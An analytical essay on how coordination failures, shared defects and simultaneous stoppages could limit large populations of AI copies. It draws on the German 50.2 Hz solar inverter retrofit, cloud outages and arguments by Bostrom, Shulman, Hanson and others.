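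By 2011 there were so many inverters that the rule had become dangerous. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study that found about 9 gigawatts of solar power could switch off at once on a sunny day. The European grid's reserve could replace only 3 gigawatts, so the frequency would have dropped sharply, possibly causing a blackout. Every inverter would have worked as designed, since the agreed rule itself would have made them switch off together.

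According to NS Energy, the four German transmission operators, the solar industry association and FNN, a technical body for electricity networks, commissioned a study from the consultancy Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) estimated that about 315,000 systems needed new settings. The work would take about three years and cost €65 million to €175 million, mostly because technicians had to visit the sites. About a third of the systems would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. The other two thirds would receive different cut-off frequencies, spread at random across types of inverter, which applies the idea of jitter to frequency instead of time.

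The government made the retrofit compulsory in 2012. The work fell behind schedule because it involved so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, but pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that 200,000 systems had been converted by August 2014. By then the ministry had found a similar danger at low frequencies. If the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, wind farms and other plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would disconnect when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014 the cabinet approved a second correction, for about 21,000 plants.

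The correction appears to have worked. pv Europe's *Fact check no increased blackout risk when sun out* rejects recent claims that solar systems would still shut down en masse above 50.2 Hz, and partly credits the 2012 ordinance. Nobody can know whether the retrofit prevented a blackout, but it removed a serious risk of one.

This problem was relatively easy to foresee. The threshold was written in the rule, officials could count the systems, and comparing 9 gigawatts with 3 was enough to reveal the danger. Even so, the warning came only after hundreds of thousands of systems had been installed, and a large disturbance could have struck during the years it took to fix them. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* recommends testing the whole system as well as its components, since each inverter could pass its own test. Intelligent copies might have done the calculation earlier, and software is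 much quicker to change than equipment on a roof.

### Which failures would remain?

Intelligent copies should be able to prevent failures when the cause is visible in the design and a simple rule is enough to stop them. These include synchronised timers, unlimited retries, cut-offs that every machine reaches at the same time, and two copies doing the same task when a shared list would have prevented it. Engineers can already prevent most of these, so the gain would come mainly from applying known remedies everywhere and checking them whenever the fleet grows.

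Race conditions, failures caused by hidden limits, and overloads in unfamiliar situations should become rarer, because copies could test more combinations and keep their models up to date. These failures are unlikely to disappear while the software keeps changing and the fleet keeps reaching new states.

Foresight could also cause some new failures. Copies might all avoid an empty road because each expects the others to take it, assume they share a convention that doesn't exist, or empty a shared pool for fear that the others will do so first. A till can't fail in these ways because it doesn't predict what other tills will do. Copies would be less exposed to these failures if they did most of their thinking about one another beforehand, while they had time to agree on a rule and test it, and then followed the rule when they had to act immediately.

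## How much would such failures limit a population of AI copies?

Such failures would probably limit a population of copies only slightly on work that can wait, but could limit it greatly on work that must not stop. Nobody has measured the effect for agents as capable as people, so any estimate has to rest on argument and comparison with existing systems. Most of the published argument addresses the narrower question of what a group gains when all its members want the same thing.

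### The case for unusually good coordination

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed advantages that digital minds could have over people in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts reprinted as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He argued that human groups are inefficient because it is nearly impossible to give all members of a large group the same purpose. A "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such problems. He added that a billion copies could periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour.

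Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argued that minds without self-interest would not need anyone to enforce cooperation, because they would not free ride. Members of a group have a reason to free ride, leaving the work to others, when they benefit whether or not they contribute. Sotala also expected copies to misunderstand one another less, because they would attach the same concepts to the same words. He was less confident about uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers, and thought they might cooperate no better than people do now.

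Shulman wrote about brain emulations, software models of particular human brains. Copies of one emulation would start with the same motives but might come to want different things as their experiences differed. His remedy was to delete each copy after a short period of work and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied the argument to a company staffed by copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), all trying to do what the chief executive wants. Companies stop growing partly because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Dai argued that the copies would eliminate almost all of these costs, and that an economy might be most efficient if copies of a single AGI controlled all of it.

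The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagined Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive. The company would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when employees pursue something other than their employer's interest. The copies would exchange their internal representations directly instead of using words, so Patel expected "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He was only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work. He also warned that a very large firm could lose touch with its market, because its internal plans need an outside test such as profit and loss.

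### Reasons for doubt

In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but "perhaps not by much", since many other things affect coordination. Organisms and companies enforce loyalty fairly well on a small scale but much less well on a large one. Copies that adapt to different jobs may also develop different values, and finding and correcting those differences could take a lot of resources.

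Hanson thought that Shulman's short-lived copies would avoid this drift but reduce innovation. If a thousand copies learn a thousand jobs, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. A firm that keeps a single version therefore has to use a generalist, which is fairly good at everything but may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman described without requiring copies to be devoted to one another, though he expected workers copied from the same trained emulation to coordinate "a bit better" than others.

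Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described an economy of brain emulations. He expected them to trust their clans, the copies of the same original person, more than people trust their families or identical twins. But he also expected favouritism within clans to be a worse problem than family nepotism is today, and thought shifting alliances between clans could make firms and cities expensive to govern. He expected work teams to combine different sources of information and styles of thinking.

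In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo compared a group of AIs with a single AGI that could do as much intellectual work as all of them together. He argued that the group would probably pursue goals less consistently, because its members might want different things even if they started out identical. They would also need structures and norms for sharing information. The parts of a single mind fit together more efficiently because one training process shapes them all. He thinks this is why a person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. However, a group can reorganise itself far more easily than anyone can redesign a brain.

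Early work on AI agents fits Ngo's point about structures. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which groups of agents coordinate through market-like rules. The institute's researchers think the system supports the idea that groups can improve through better rules as well as stronger models.

### Agreement about goals is not enough

The two sides disagree less about software failures than their conclusions suggest, because Dai's estimate covers only the problems caused by differences in values. Shared goals would remove free riding and office politics from a population of copies, but they would not remove race conditions or overloaded servers, which occur even among programs that have no values.

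Patel's claim about communication goes further. Near-perfect communication would prevent many failures in which one copy lacks information that another has. But messages still take time to arrive, and accurate news can cause a stampede if every copy receives it at once and reacts the same way.

Some of the proposed advantages would also spread mistakes. If a billion copies synchronise their memories every hour, a harmful entry can reach all of them within an hour, much as the blank fields in Google's policy data reached every region within seconds. A company that runs on one executive's vision has nobody with a different view to notice if that vision is wrong. Regularly replacing copies, as Shulman describes, would help with some failures, because a fresh copy does not inherit a confused conversation or a long queue of old work, but every replacement would share any defect in the saved state.

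### A steady loss of efficiency

A coordination failure can limit a population of AI copies either by constantly wasting a little of its effort or by stopping every copy at once. Economic models often leave out the constant waste. For example, the research group Epoch AI assumes in a simplified calculation that doubling the number of copies doubles output.

Part of any shortfall comes from the work itself. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for the gain from adding processors to a job. If a share *f* of the job can be divided among *n* processors and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as it would on one. By this formula, if 95 per cent of a project can be divided, 1,000 perfectly coordinated copies would finish it only about 20 times as fast as one copy. Larger projects may gain more, because the divisible part often grows with the project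 while the rest stays the same size.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. This limit on parallel work would remain even if the copies never got in each other's way, so it is not a coordination failure.

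Coordination failures reduce output further. If they waste a fixed 20 per cent of every copy's time, the operator can make up for it by running 25 per cent more copies. This costs money but does not limit what the population can do, as long as hardware is available.

A loss that grows with the size of the group is more serious. Suppose each copy loses 0.1 per cent of its time for every other copy in its group, through waiting, messages and conflicting changes. A group of 100 then does the work of about 90 copies, and a group of 500 does the work of about 250. Beyond that size, adding copies reduces the total, and a group of 1,000 achieves almost nothing. But if the operator can divide the 1,000 copies into ten groups of 100 that rarely need to interact, they do the work of about 900.

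The numbers in this example are invented, and the real loss depends on the job. Copies that answer separate customers' questions might lose almost nothing. On closely connected programming tasks, pairs of agents have succeeded about half as often as one agent that did both parts.

Losses measured in the laboratory cannot be used to forecast losses among capable agents. The 50 copies that jammed the two roads ran a small model without reasoning, and other models or wordings gave very different results. Researchers who want to study a failure also choose conditions likely to produce it. But the experiments could also understate losses, since short tests with a few dozen agents are unlikely to expose latent defects.

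### When everyone stops at once

A simultaneous stoppage can do serious harm even if it barely changes average availability over the year. Suppose each of 1,000 copies is down for 14.5 hours in a year, roughly the length of the AWS outage of October 2025. Each copy is still available for 99.83 per cent of the year's 8,760 hours. The population loses 14,500 hours of work whether the copies stop separately or together.

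If the 1,000 copies stop at unrelated times, fewer than two are down at any moment, on average, and the others can cover for them. But if they all stop together, no work gets done for 14.5 hours. An intruder who needed ten hours without interference to steal files from a company network guarded by the copies would have enough time only if they all stopped together. Such a stoppage could also decide an auction or a race to repair a security flaw, while the same number of lost hours spread over unrelated times would make almost no difference.

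Whether the stoppage matters depends on when it happens. If a contest takes place on one particular day and the stoppage begins at a random time in the year, the chance that they overlap at all is (24 + 14.5)/8,760, or about one in 230. But critical days often bring heavier loads and unfamiliar situations, which make a failure more likely, and an opponent who knows how to trigger the failure can choose the day.

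Copying is a weaker defence against such a stoppage than against separate losses. Shulman imagined a society of copies that would find it bearable to lose 90 per cent of its members in a war, because the survivors could quickly replace them. This works if some healthy copies survive. If a shared defect makes every copy crash on the same input, there may be no survivors, and new copies will crash too until someone removes the input or the defect.

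### Conditions that make failure likelier or costlier

When groups of copies share a dependency, its failure can take them all down at once. Suppose each of two groups is down for 14.5 hours a year. If their failures were independent, they would be down together for about a minute and a half a year on average. If a tenth of each group's downtime comes from something they share, such as a model provider or a data centre, they are down together for nearly an hour and a half. That is about 60 times as long, even though each group's total downtime is the same.

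Spare capacity determines how quickly a population catches up after a stoppage. If the copies normally use 80 per cent of their capacity and all their work can wait, they need 58 hours to clear the backlog from a stoppage of 14.5 hours. At 95 per cent, they need about eleven and a half days. Competition could push populations towards the higher figure. Shulman expected firms in a competitive market to keep adding emulations until each one earned only enough to pay for its hardware. Such a firm would find it hard to leave machines idle for emergencies.

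Failures are more likely in new surroundings because tests and agreed rules reflect what their designers expected. A population that moves from answering customers to running a factory may depend on equipment and limits that nobody has examined, so the first weeks after the change could be much riskier than people would expect from its earlier record.

Not having rehearsed a recovery mainly makes the failure last longer, as it did when AWS's lease system collapsed in 2025. Copies may think faster than engineers, but they would still have to find out, while the system is failing, which repairs are safe.

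Repair tools can also fail along with the system they are meant to repair. If a population of copies did its own maintenance, the copies making repairs would depend on the same part that broke. If a bad update stopped every copy that could undo updates, someone else would have to undo it.

### Conditions that soften failures

Splitting the copies into independent groups limits the damage most reliably, but separate data centres don't make groups fully independent, because groups running the same model share its defects. Running a different model or an older version in one group gives only partial protection.

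Varied inputs can keep a shared defect from stopping every copy at once. If a certain kind of document makes a copy fail, copies working on different documents will encounter the problem at different times. The first failures can then serve as a warning, unless every copy reads the harmful document during the next synchronisation.

Rolling out changes in stages gives operators a similar warning, and they could do this with new instructions and memories as well as new software. The copies would then learn from one another more slowly.

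Copies held in reserve can take over if they have not received the change that caused the failure. An inactive copy is a file, so storing it costs very little, but running it requires hardware. After a software fault, the operator may be able to reuse the machines that ran the failed copies. After a power failure, the reserve needs machines elsewhere. In both cases, the operator has to start the reserve gradually to avoid a thundering herd.

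### What cloud services can and cannot show

Famous cloud outages do not show that copies would be crippled, since they are memorable partly because the services usually work. A population of copies that loses 14.5 hours in a year still has about 8,745 hours in which to work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year is absent for more than three quarters of it, and whole offices close together at night and on holidays. However, outages come without notice, so people cannot arrange cover as they can for a scheduled office closure.

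Cloud services became reliable with the help of outside operators and through years of repairs after incidents, so their usual reliability does not show that copies would be safe. AWS, for example, has changed its systems after repeated major outages. A population of copies with a new way of working would not yet have such a history. It might build one up faster, because a large population encounters more unusual situations in a month than a small one does in years, but it would have to survive the failures it learned from.

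Cloud programs also do fairly narrow jobs, and operators can usually tell when they have failed because requests return errors. Agents, however, can fail without stopping. A population that spent a month on a mistaken plan would still have 100 per cent availability, and its members might agree throughout. A count of outages would omit such losses, including the kind Patel warns about, in which firms lose touch with their markets.

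The most important difference may be whether the operators are part of the system that fails. Engineers could restore DynamoDB's records by hand in October 2025 because they did not run on DynamoDB themselves. A population of copies could keep helpers outside the system, such as people, a different model or a simple program that restores the last working version. Human helpers would also have to understand the system well enough to repair it, which would become harder if the copies changed it faster than people could follow.
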